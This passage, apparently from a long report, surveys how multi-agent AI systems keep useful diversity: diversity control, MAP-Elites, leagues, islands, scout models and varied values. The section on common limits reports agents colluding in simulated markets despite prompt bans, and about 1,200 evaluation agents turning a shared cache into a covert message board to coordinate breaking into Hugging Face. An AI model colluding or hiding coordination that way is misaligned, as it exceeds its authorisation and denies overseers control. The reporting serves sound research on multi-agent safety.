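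In a one-step game with four agents and four goals, trained agents gained exactly as much from being different from one another as the theory predicted. In simulated navigation, the theory correctly predicted which reward rules favoured differences between agents, but not the size of the gain. A program also adjusted the reward rule to widen the gap between teams with separate networks and teams with a shared one. It started from plain averages and arrived at the kind of rule that the theory predicts will favour differences.

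### Requiring agents to behave differently

A developer can also add a bonus for behaving differently. One such bonus, from 2021, is high when an agent's path reveals which agent it is. But a bonus changes the aim of training. For example, one strategy might earn 10 points with a measured diversity of 0, and another 8 points with a diversity of 4. If the developer adds a quarter of the diversity to the score, the better strategy still scores higher, 10 to 9. If the developer adds all of it, the worse strategy scores higher, 12 to 10.

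Bettini and colleagues' method, Diversity Control (DiCo), instead fixes the amount of diversity in advance and leaves the reward alone. For this it needs a measure of diversity. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, proposed the following one, known as SND:

SND = average of W(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o)) over all pairs of agents i, j and all observations o.

Here πᵢ(o) is agent i's probability distribution over actions when it observes o. The observations come from the agents' own runs. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For agents that act without randomness, W is the distance between their actions.

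If three agents push with forces of 0, 0 and 3, the pairwise distances are 0, 3 and 3, so the SND, their mean, is 2. A fourth agent that also pushes with a force of 0 lowers it to 1.5, because more of the team's behaviour is redundant. SND compares actions rather than parameters because two networks with different parameters may behave identically.

The Wasserstein distance also suits agents that have become nearly certain what to do. If two normal distributions have means of 0 and 1, and their shared standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the Wasserstein distance between them stays at 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure, rises from 50 to 5,000.

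DiCo builds each agent's action from a shared part and a personal part:

πᵢ(o) = shared(o) + (target SND / current SND) × personalᵢ(o).

The current SND is the diversity of the personal parts before scaling. Suppose the shared network outputs a force of 5, and two agents' personal networks add 1 and −1. The current SND is then 2. If the target is 6, DiCo multiplies the personal parts by 3, and the agents push with forces of 8 and 2. If training shrinks the personal parts, the multiplier grows, so the agents cannot go back to acting alike.

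The target is an average, so agents can still act alike in some situations and very differently in others. In the two-goal task, they differed most in the area between the goals, where they had to go in opposite directions.

In a game of tag, chasers with separate networks and no diversity target reached a diversity of 0.3. When Bettini and colleagues required 0.6, the reward almost doubled. In one run, a chaser followed the agent they were chasing around an obstacle while its partner went the other way to cut it off. In another, one chaser blocked the escape routes while the other did the tagging.

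More diversity is not always better. In two-a-side football experiments, Bettini and colleagues found that a diversity target of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. In a five-a-side game with kicking, teams with separate networks and no diversity target became extremely diverse and failed to learn the task. According to the researchers, they failed because the players could not share skills that all of them needed, such as dribbling. Each result comes from only three training runs per setting.

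### Difference for its own sake

Agents can meet a diversity target with differences that are useless. Bettini and colleagues tested this by giving two agents the same goal, so the ideal diversity was 0. With a low diversity target, both agents reached the goal and behaved differently mostly when they were away from it. With a target of 1, only one agent reached the goal, and the other met the diversity target by doing something else. Even when the agents had separate goals, a target of 1.5 made training unstable because they could no longer act alike where they needed to.

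Agents can also meet the target without behaving differently. Suppose a simulator limits forces to 1 and two agents ask for 9 and 3. Their measured difference is 6, but the simulator cuts both forces to 1, so the agents do the same thing. DiCo's developers added a penalty for the largest amount by which any agent exceeds the limit, which here is 8. This works because the limit is a number, but no such limit separates new ideas from the gibberish that Kong and colleagues got when they rewarded varied conversation.

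Developers can also set a minimum or a range instead of an exact target, or train teams at several targets and keep the one that does best on the task. Trying several targets takes a lot of computation, and Bettini and colleagues say DiCo's main limitation is that choosing a target requires knowledge of the task. For example, when four agents had to push a package from inside it, teams with a target of 0 or 0.1 learned fastest.

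### Keeping the best of each kind

Another safeguard is to let unusual solutions compete on quality, but only against similar ones. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that does this. The user chooses a score and a few features, and the features define a grid. Each cell holds the highest-scoring solution found so far with that cell's features.

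The search starts with a few random solutions. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, modifies a copy of its solution, and measures the copy's score and features. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution.

Suppose the firm uses MAP-Elites to find a program for collecting prices. The score is the percentage of shops the program reads correctly. One feature is whether the program reads a page's code or a picture of the page, and the other is whether it sends a shop few or many requests, so the grid has four cells.

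| Program | Modified from | Cell | Score | What happens | Total of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random start | Code, few requests | 40 | Fills an empty cell | 40 |
| 2 | Random start | Code, many requests | 55 | Fills an empty cell | 95 |
| 3 | 2 | Code, many requests | 50 | Loses to program 2 | 95 |
| 4 | 1 | Picture, few requests | 15 | Fills an empty cell | 110 |
| 5 | 4 | Picture, many requests | 35 | Fills an empty cell | 145 |
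| 6 | 5 | Picture, many requests | 70 | Replaces program 5 | 180 |

Program 4 has the lowest score, but it leads to program 6, which has the highest. A search that only modified the best program would have discarded program 4 and kept working on program 2. Mouret and Clune say that MAP-Elites often finds a better top solution than ordinary search for similar reasons, although they present their experiments as preliminary.

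The total in the last column is the QD-score, which *GAE* (2026) describes as combining quality and coverage. It never falls, because only a better program can replace one already in the grid. A useless program that fills an empty cell adds little to the score.

The grid protects useful differences only if its features reflect how the programs work. If the firm sorted programs by length, copies of one method padded with comments could fill every cell. *RankEvolve* (2026), a system that evolves algorithms for retrieving documents, sorts programs by their length and by how much their text differs from other programs' text. Both measures are easy to calculate, but two programs could differ in both and still work the same way.

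The score also needs protection, because a program that exploits it can take over a cell. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) adds a second agent that reviews programs and rejects those that exploit the scoring.

### Leagues and islands

A population can also stay varied if its members face different opponents or descend from different ancestors. The best-known example of using different opponents is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019.

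An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock loses to a new version that always plays paper. The next version plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. An agent that has to do well against saved versions of all three must learn to mix its moves.

AlphaStar therefore trained in a league. Its main agents played against one another and against saved copies of league members. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. Saved copies of the exploiters joined the league, so the main agents had to learn to beat them. Exploiters could then restart from a model trained on human games and look for another weakness.

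An exploiter did not have to be a good all-round player, but it was rewarded for unusual play only if it won. Strouse and colleagues later used saved partners in a similar way to train cooperative cooking agents. Bettini and colleagues cite work from 2023 that used MAP-Elites to find varied teams of agents.

Islands keep lines of descent apart. They are common in evolutionary program search, in which a language model modifies programs, an evaluator scores them, and some become the parents of new programs. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve made this approach well known.

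Suppose one method for collecting prices starts with a score of 60 and can reach 70, while another starts at 50 and can reach 90. In a single population that keeps only the best programs, descendants of the first method soon replace the second. If the second method has its own island, its descendants compete only with each other and have time to improve. Programs from the first method may still take over if they arrive before the second method outscores them. Rare migration gives the second method more time, as the slow networks do in Lazer and Friedman's simulations.

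In *RankEvolve*, each island has its own MAP-Elites grid. At regular intervals, a fraction of its best programs moves to neighbouring islands, but no program migrates twice. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that keeps up to 25 programs on five islands by default. It picks the best program on an island as the next parent with probability 0.7 and explores with probability 0.3.

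### Models that keep making the same changes

Archives and islands can preserve only the variety that the language model produces. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured how much variety a model produces without selection. They asked it to modify a short program that steers an agent around a grid, then to keep modifying each result for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, good or bad.

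They counted distinct programs and distinct "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but leave out the details. "If there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard to the right, turn right, otherwise do nothing". The table gives averages for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite under four instructions, and for a traditional method that replaces a random part of the program without a language model.

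| Change requested | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| Slight restructuring | 44 | 16 |
| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |
| None (random replacement) | About 270 | 143 |

The model often returned to programs it had already written, and some runs ended up alternating between two of them, even though the small changes it was asked for could have added up over 300 steps. Across 50 instructions and three starting programs, 87% of runs produced fewer than 20 skeletons.

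The number of distinct programs also depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301, a new program at every step. The models ranked in much the same order under all four instructions, so if a model keeps repeating itself, switching models may help more than changing the prompt.

Prompt wording still matters a great deal. On Gemini alone, changing it moved the count from under 10 to over 250, and similar-seeming instructions could give very different results. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and instruction only once, so the model ranking is less certain than the effect of wording. They also did not run the programs, so the 301 distinct programs could include many that behave identically or do nothing useful.

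### Do archives and islands lead to better programs?

If models tend to repeat themselves, systems with archives and islands might find better programs. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, using 30 search designs, four open models and three mathematical problems, such as packing circles. Their baseline always modified the best program found so far. They then added parts step by step from OpenEvolve, an open system that uses MAP-Elites and islands.

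No design was reliably best across the 12 combinations of model and problem. Keeping a larger archive of good programs brought no significant gains by itself. Occasionally choosing a parent from the whole history helped with some combinations and hurt with others. Full versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler designs.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports the opposite for its own system. In its tests, the system beat AlphaEvolve's results only when it used MAP-Elites, and fell short with a simple population that replaced its worst member. Gupta and colleagues' study is better evidence about search systems in general because it covers more than 3.1 million model outputs and compares each design with 30 or 100 runs of the baseline.

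It may be less fair to islands, though, because each run had only 160 to 1,600 attempts. Five islands that share 160 attempts get 32 each, which gives a weak but promising method few chances to improve. The models were also fairly small. Operators should therefore test archives and islands on their own problem rather than assume they will help.

### Agents that settle on one partner

Agents in a varied population also need to find out which of the others can help them. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, asked a model to send 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt included both peers' records and a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

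Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, and it was often the worse one. A standard rule called UCB avoids this by choosing the peer with the highest value of

success rate + √(ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the agent has asked that peer. Suppose that after 20 rounds, peer A has been right once in 3 attempts and peer B 9 times in 17. A's value is 0.33 + 1.00 = 1.33, and B's is 0.53 + 0.42 = 0.95. The rule picks A because three attempts are too few to write it off.

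In a version where one peer was right 60% of the time and the other 40%, Qwen ended up mostly using the worse peer in 50% of runs. Including the UCB formula in the prompt cut this to 23%, and giving the model the calculated values cut it to zero. Qwen could follow the rule when given these values but could not reliably apply it by itself.

Choi and colleagues saw the same problem in groups. For each question, ten Qwen agents each held a different passage, and only two passages contained the evidence. The most useful peer changed from question to question, but agents prompted to explore often kept asking the same peer, and they did worse than agents that chose peers at random. In a group with different models, GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen model in 294 of 297 interactions.

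The researchers' remedy, Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration (MACE), trains a separate rule for choosing peers and leaves the language models unchanged. The rule estimates how useful consulting each peer would be from how much the peer's answer differs from the agent's own and from the other peers', how well the peer has done before, and how far the discussion has gone. Like UCB, it adds a bonus for uncertainty.

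Agents using MACE chose better peers than prompted agents or agents choosing at random. The advantage remained after the researchers stopped updating the rule, and it carried over to a new set of questions. MACE has some protection against useless difference, because it learns from whether an answer was correct and whether the consultation improved it. Agents will not keep choosing a peer for long if it merely disagrees a lot. But training the rule requires known correct answers, so the firm could train it only on shops whose prices it had already checked.

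## How many agents should explore, and what should all of them share?

An operator whose agents search in usefully different ways still has to decide how many of them should search, because an agent that spends the day looking for a new way to read shop prices collects no prices that day. A simple model with invented numbers shows what the best share of searchers depends on.

### A model of scouts

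A population has N agents. A share s of them are scouts, which only search and earn nothing. The others use the best option the group knows, which pays each of them 1 per step. In each step there is a probability c that a different option becomes the best one. From then until a scout finds it, the others earn only r. Each scout has a probability p of finding it in any step, so if the scouts search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

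q = 1 − (1 − p)^(sN).

The group loses track of the best option at rate c and finds it again at rate q, so in the long run it knows the best option for a fraction q/(q + c) of the time. The average payoff per agent is

(1 − s)(r + (1 − r)q/(q + c)).

The table gives this payoff for N = 100, p = 0.02 and r = 0.2.

| Scouts | c = 0.1, independent scouts | c = 0.1, identical scouts | c = 0.01, independent scouts | c = 0.01, identical scouts |
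|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The best share of scouts is about 15% when an option stays best for ten steps on average, and about 6% when it stays best for a hundred. If all the scouts search identically, q stays at 0.02 however many there are, so every scout after the first is wasted.

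The operator doesn't need to find the exact best share. With frequent changes, anything from 10 to 20 independent scouts gives an average payoff within 0.02 of the maximum. Too few scouts is worse than too many, because five give 0.56 and 25 give 0.63. The best share also depends on how bad the old option becomes. If it still yields 0.8 after a change, the best share with frequent changes falls to 5%, and scouting raises the average payoff only from 0.80 to 0.85.

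The share of foragers that scout in honeybee colonies is in a similar range, from 5% to 35%. This similarity is not evidence for the model, because other values of p and r would give different shares.

### Fixed and rotating scouts

In the model, it makes no difference which agents scout, so 15 permanent scouts do as well as 15 newly chosen at each step. Real permanent scouts can have their own tools and instructions, but they may also have permanent blind spots. If each agent is unable to recognise half of all new options, independently of the others, three permanent scouts will all miss one new option in eight, however long they search. Rotating the scouts would eventually bring in an agent that can recognise the missed option, unless all the agents share the blind spot because they run on the same underlying model.

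Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe a population with permanent roles, in which about ten thousand AI researchers are directed by a few hundred "principal investigators". Some of these are mavericks, which propose risky work, and others are followers, which extend directions that already show results. Skeptics try to replicate or refute what the others report. A human sets the mix of roles and the budget but assigns no tasks. Asaria and colleagues describe their proportions as initial settings, and they have not yet compared this population with a differently organised one that has the same computing budget.

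In *SwarmResearch*, exploring is a temporary role. A coordinating agent starts a new agent for each attempt and assigns it to explore or refine. By default, the coordinator gradually concentrated the agents on the single best approach, so the developers had to prompt it to send explorers back to the original program when progress stalled. In a simplified version, a coordinator that varied the number of parallel agents outperformed the best fixed-number arrangement on four of five tasks.

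Agents are unlikely to return to exploring on their own. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) found that every type of agent it tested moved from exploring to refining as work went on, and did so faster than people had in the same machine-learning competitions.

A lottery is a simple way to rotate the role. At each step, every agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and scouts if the number is below 0.15. A population of 100 will usually have between 11 and 19 scouts, which is close enough to the best share. A population of nine will have no scouts in 23% of steps, so a small group needs a rota instead.

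### Scouts on call

In the model, agents do much better if they search only when results get worse than if some of them scout permanently. All the agents earn 1 while the known option is still the best. If all 100 stop to search when payoffs fall, they find the new option with probability q = 0.87 per step. The average payoff is then q/(q + c), where c is the probability per step that the best option changes. This is 0.90 when changes are frequent and 0.99 when they are rare, compared with at best 0.66 and 0.88 for permanent scouts.

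Scouts on call keep this advantage only if the alarm is reliable. When changes are rare, permanent scouts do better if false alarms stop everyone in more than about 11% of steps. Scouts on call have a more serious problem when a better option appears while the old one stays as good as before, as when the short branch opened late on the ants' double bridge. No alarm goes off, so they never look for the new option, while permanent scouts find it as quickly as any other.

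Many recent systems instead react when results stop improving. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has no permanent scouts. It prompts any agent that has made no progress for several rounds to reassess its direction, and the agent may then continue, revise its approach or switch to another. *MLEvolve* (2026) has one trigger for when a single line of work stalls and another for when the whole search does. Such triggers can go off even when results are steady, so they may help agents find a better option they hadn't noticed, but they will also interrupt agents whose method is still the best one.

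Four CORAL agents cut the running time of a test program to 1,103 processor cycles, compared with 1,350 for a single agent and 1,363 for the best earlier result. But the four agents made 596 attempts to the single agent's 56, so the extra attempts may explain much of the difference.

*SpecEvo* (2026) uses both permanent and triggered exploration. Four processes continuously generate new candidate programs, and as progress slows they start more often from lower-ranked programs. A separate component combines good programs while the search is going well. It makes a targeted correction to the best program when the search slows, and if the search stalls badly, it introduces a strategy that no existing program uses.

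A few permanent scouts, with more on call, would let the firm deal with both a broken method and a better one that nobody has noticed.

Agents must also know that a change is possible. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. One server had failed and then recovered, but a status report that was always two rounds late still listed it as unavailable. The researchers first had every agent use the other server for two rounds, then let the 12 with unfinished jobs choose. Agents given only basic instructions or a reminder of the rules never chose the recovered server in 1,152 choices.

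A 69-word description of how the server might recover changed this, but only when paired with a detailed report that dated each server's figures separately. With that report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the recovered server 58% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it 99% of the time. With a shorter report, the rate was only about 1%. The firm could help its agents similarly by telling them that a data feed that once refused them may reopen, and by dating every entry in their notes.

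### When to share a find

The model assumes that all agents hear of a find at once. Delay is harmful when conditions change quickly. With c = 0.1, a find that the group holds back for five steps is out of date 41% of the time when the others receive it, compared with 5% for c = 0.01.

Sharing nothing also wastes work. In one test, *AutoScientists* (2026) ran six agents that could not see one another's results. Five made the same first improvement within their first two experiments, and duplicates took up about a third of the budget. The agents that got further followed separate paths to solutions that could not be combined.

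Sharing everything can make all the agents drop their own ideas for the best one so far, as happened in Lazer and Friedman's simulations. *SwarmResearch* therefore shows each agent only the earlier work its own solution builds on, while the coordinator sees summaries of everything. With the same budget of $50 per task, it did better on 10 of 15 tasks than CORAL, whose agents all read a common memory, and tied on two. Its typical attempt changed 3.2 times as many lines of code as CORAL's. Each system ran only once per task, some of the margins are tiny, and the systems differ in other ways besides what their agents share.

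Agents that share their work can explore more widely than isolated agents. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), agents that worked alone converged over time on a small set of genes, while agents with a shared archive covered a wider range. The archive may have helped by showing agents what others had already done.

An operator could therefore share different things at different times. A list of what agents have tried, including failures, should go out immediately because it prevents duplicates. The leading solution could wait until agents have had time to develop alternatives, unless the old method has broken and everyone needs a replacement now. Asaria and colleagues delay sharing in this way by having their researchers present results at periodic conferences. Writing alone first and working in subgroups also delay sharing, with mixed results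 for research proposals.

The evidence for such delays comes mostly from other settings. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites earlier work in which intermittent communication could outperform constant communication because it restored independent exploration. The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) concludes that groups of language-model agents do best with a moderate number of links, enough to spread useful information but not every mistake.

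### When everyone follows the same find

A find can also attract more agents than it can serve. In the last round of Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, nine agents still had jobs to finish. The recovered server could take six jobs and the other could take two. If m agents choose the first and b choose the second, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

Nine agents complete eight jobs when seven use the recovered server and two use the other, but only six jobs when all nine use the recovered server. If each agent independently chooses the recovered server with the same probability, the highest average they can reach is 7.40 jobs, at a probability of 74%.

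When the researchers showed all nine agents a record of one successful request to the recovered server, four of the five models sent nearly every request there and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88 jobs.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one.

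| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Across all groups, the share of requests to each server was almost the same whether the numbers were shared or different. Different numbers helped because they divided the agents within each group. This is good evidence that copies of one model can spread out if their inputs differ, though the effect depends on the model. Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose the recovered server regardless of the numbers, but it divided its requests well when an explicit rule assigned each number to a server. The firm could use such a rule to prevent all fifty agents from using a new data feed at once if the feed blocks heavy users.

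### What coordination and differences cost

The scout model leaves out the overhead of coordination, which can be larger than that of scouting. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, all with the same tools and total computing budget. The first version covered 180 configurations of models, teams and tasks. The current version adds two benchmarks, bringing the total to 260 configurations.

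The table shows the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change with two kinds of team. In independent teams, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs. In centralised teams, one agent assigns the work and checks it.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
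| Planning in *Minecraft* | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |

Teams did well on financial analysis because agents could study a company's filings, news and operations separately. But in *Minecraft* planning, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the ingredients and craft the item, while a team spent much of its budget discussing who would do what. The most robust pattern was that adding agents rarely helped when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

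Independent teams took 58% more reasoning turns than single agents. Teams whose agents debated with one another took 263% more, centralised teams 285% more, and teams that combined debate with centralisation 515% more. These are averages over all the tasks, so they do not show how the increase varied with the type of work.

The study's best-known figures concern error amplification. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary for Google Research, reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on an analysis of the agents' transcripts, and are not comparisons of failure rates. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often.

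These results are also not a fair test of independent scouts. The program that combined the independent agents' outputs did not compare them or take a vote, so it could not pick a good answer from among several bad ones. The firm can check each fix against the prices on a shop's page, so failed attempts would harm the firm much less.

Most of these teams used a single model, so the figures measure the loss from using several agents rather than from mixing models. In a smaller test on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed models of different ability. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2 points above. In centralised teams, strong models were more useful as workers than as coordinators. An operator who has to include a weaker model might therefore do better to make it the coordinator,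 although this evidence comes from one benchmark.

Varied work is also harder to check. While trying to make a language model run faster, one *SwarmResearch* agent changed how the system accepts or rejects draft words, and reported a speed-up with a plausible explanation. The developers collected more data and found the explanation was wrong. They warn that *SwarmResearch* produces ideas quickly, but reviewing them carefully takes a lot of effort.

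Asaria and colleagues had a similar experience with their main result, a way to reach the same model quality with about 30% less computing. Several labs in their population tested the underlying claim and got differing results. One lab had rebuilt the training data, so its baseline was far from the earlier lab's and their results were hard to compare directly.

If checking each scout's reports takes half of another agent's time, the first factor in the scout model's payoff becomes 1 − 1.5s. When changes are frequent, this lowers the best share of scouts from 15% to 12% and the best payoff from 0.66 to 0.61.

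### Common goals and limits

The firm benefits from varied methods because its agents share a goal, so when one finds a fix, the other 49 can adopt it. If some agents aimed for accurate prices and others for as few requests as possible, a success for one group might be a failure for the other, and the operator would have no single score for choosing between their fixes. Agents that share a goal can still have different jobs. In AlphaStar, for example, the exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents.

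The case for common safety limits is stronger. The calculation that favours varied search works against the operator when a single failure is enough to do harm. If each of fifty agents independently has a 0.01 chance of breaking into a shop's private database, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or 0.39. If the agents have different limits, the loosest one may determine how safe the population is.

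If the limit that all fifty agents share has a flaw, they may all fail together. Operators can reduce this risk by enforcing the limit with several different checks, without loosening it for any agent.

Written instructions may not be enough to prevent unwanted coordination between agents. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated markets in which enforced rules reduced severe collusion between agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while banning collusion in the agents' prompts did not reliably reduce it. They also describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations turned a shared software cache into a message board. Without their operators intending it, the agents used the board to divide up the work of breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

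*Human Values Matter* reports that giving simulated communities of agents the wrong values could lead to collapse, deception and power-seeking. This is a reason to choose core values carefully, but it does not show whether a community with varied values would have done worse than a uniform one.

### The case for varied values

Some populations have no single goal to share. If agents advise a city on its budget, the residents they represent will disagree about what matters most. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training models on average preferences erases legitimate differences between people. *Societal and technological progress* questions the assumption that rational agents would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough.

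Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, measured how much agents' values differ when a prompt assigns each one a nationality. Five agents answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey as typical respondents from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The distance between agents x and y is

√(Σ(xₖ − yₖ)²) / √(ΣΔₖ²),

where xₖ and yₖ are their answers to question k, and Δₖ is the largest possible difference on that question. Suppose two agents answer two questions on a scale from 1 to 4. If they give opposite extremes on one and the same answer on the other, their distance is 3/√18, or 0.71. The diversity score is the average distance over all pairs, multiplied by 100.

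The most common human answers in the five countries had a diversity of 44.1. When one model played all five agents, diversity ranged from 20.4 to 36.1 across 18 models. Some of this diversity was random, since five agents all assigned to China still scored between 4.6 and 15.2. Choosing the best mix of models raised the top score by only 1.65 points. When agents saw one another's answers before responding again, diversity fell by an average of 1.27 points and did not recover in later rounds.

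Accuracy about each country was a poor guide to diversity. Across the 18 models, the correlation between the two was −0.12, although with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from −0.56 to 0.37. An operator who checks only whether each agent resembles the people it represents could therefore miss that the agents have become too similar to one another.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether diversity affects a group decision. They took the most and least diverse sets of five countries and had the agents vote on 13 public projects, such as green energy, security cameras and mental health services. Each agent chose four projects, and the researchers repeated the vote 20 times. The diverse group spread its 400 votes over many more projects than the other group, which concentrated on a few.

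The researchers acknowledge that something other than diversity may have caused the difference, since the two groups represented different countries. They also based each project on one of the survey's categories of values, so agents that disagreed in the survey were likely to vote differently. The result is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of decisions. A wider spread of votes also isn't always better, since a city with an urgent problem may need to put most of its money into one project.

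Varied values might also help a group of agents keep its principles, which is useful only if those principles were good to begin with. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated communities of agents that talked freely and wrote constitutions, and found that values were more stable in the more diverse communities.

These arguments support varied values, but not different safety limits, among agents that represent people or judge proposals. The agents that advise the city can disagree about parks and policing while following the same voting rule and ban on falsifying votes.

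Even a population with one goal can use judges with different standards. In Asaria and colleagues' population, three judges score every research proposal, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness. The boldness judge's scores were about 12 points lower than the others' on a 100-point scale. If the operator adds up the three scores, marking every proposal down by the same amount doesn't change which ones get funding. The boldness judge can change that only by ranking the proposals in a different order from the other judges.
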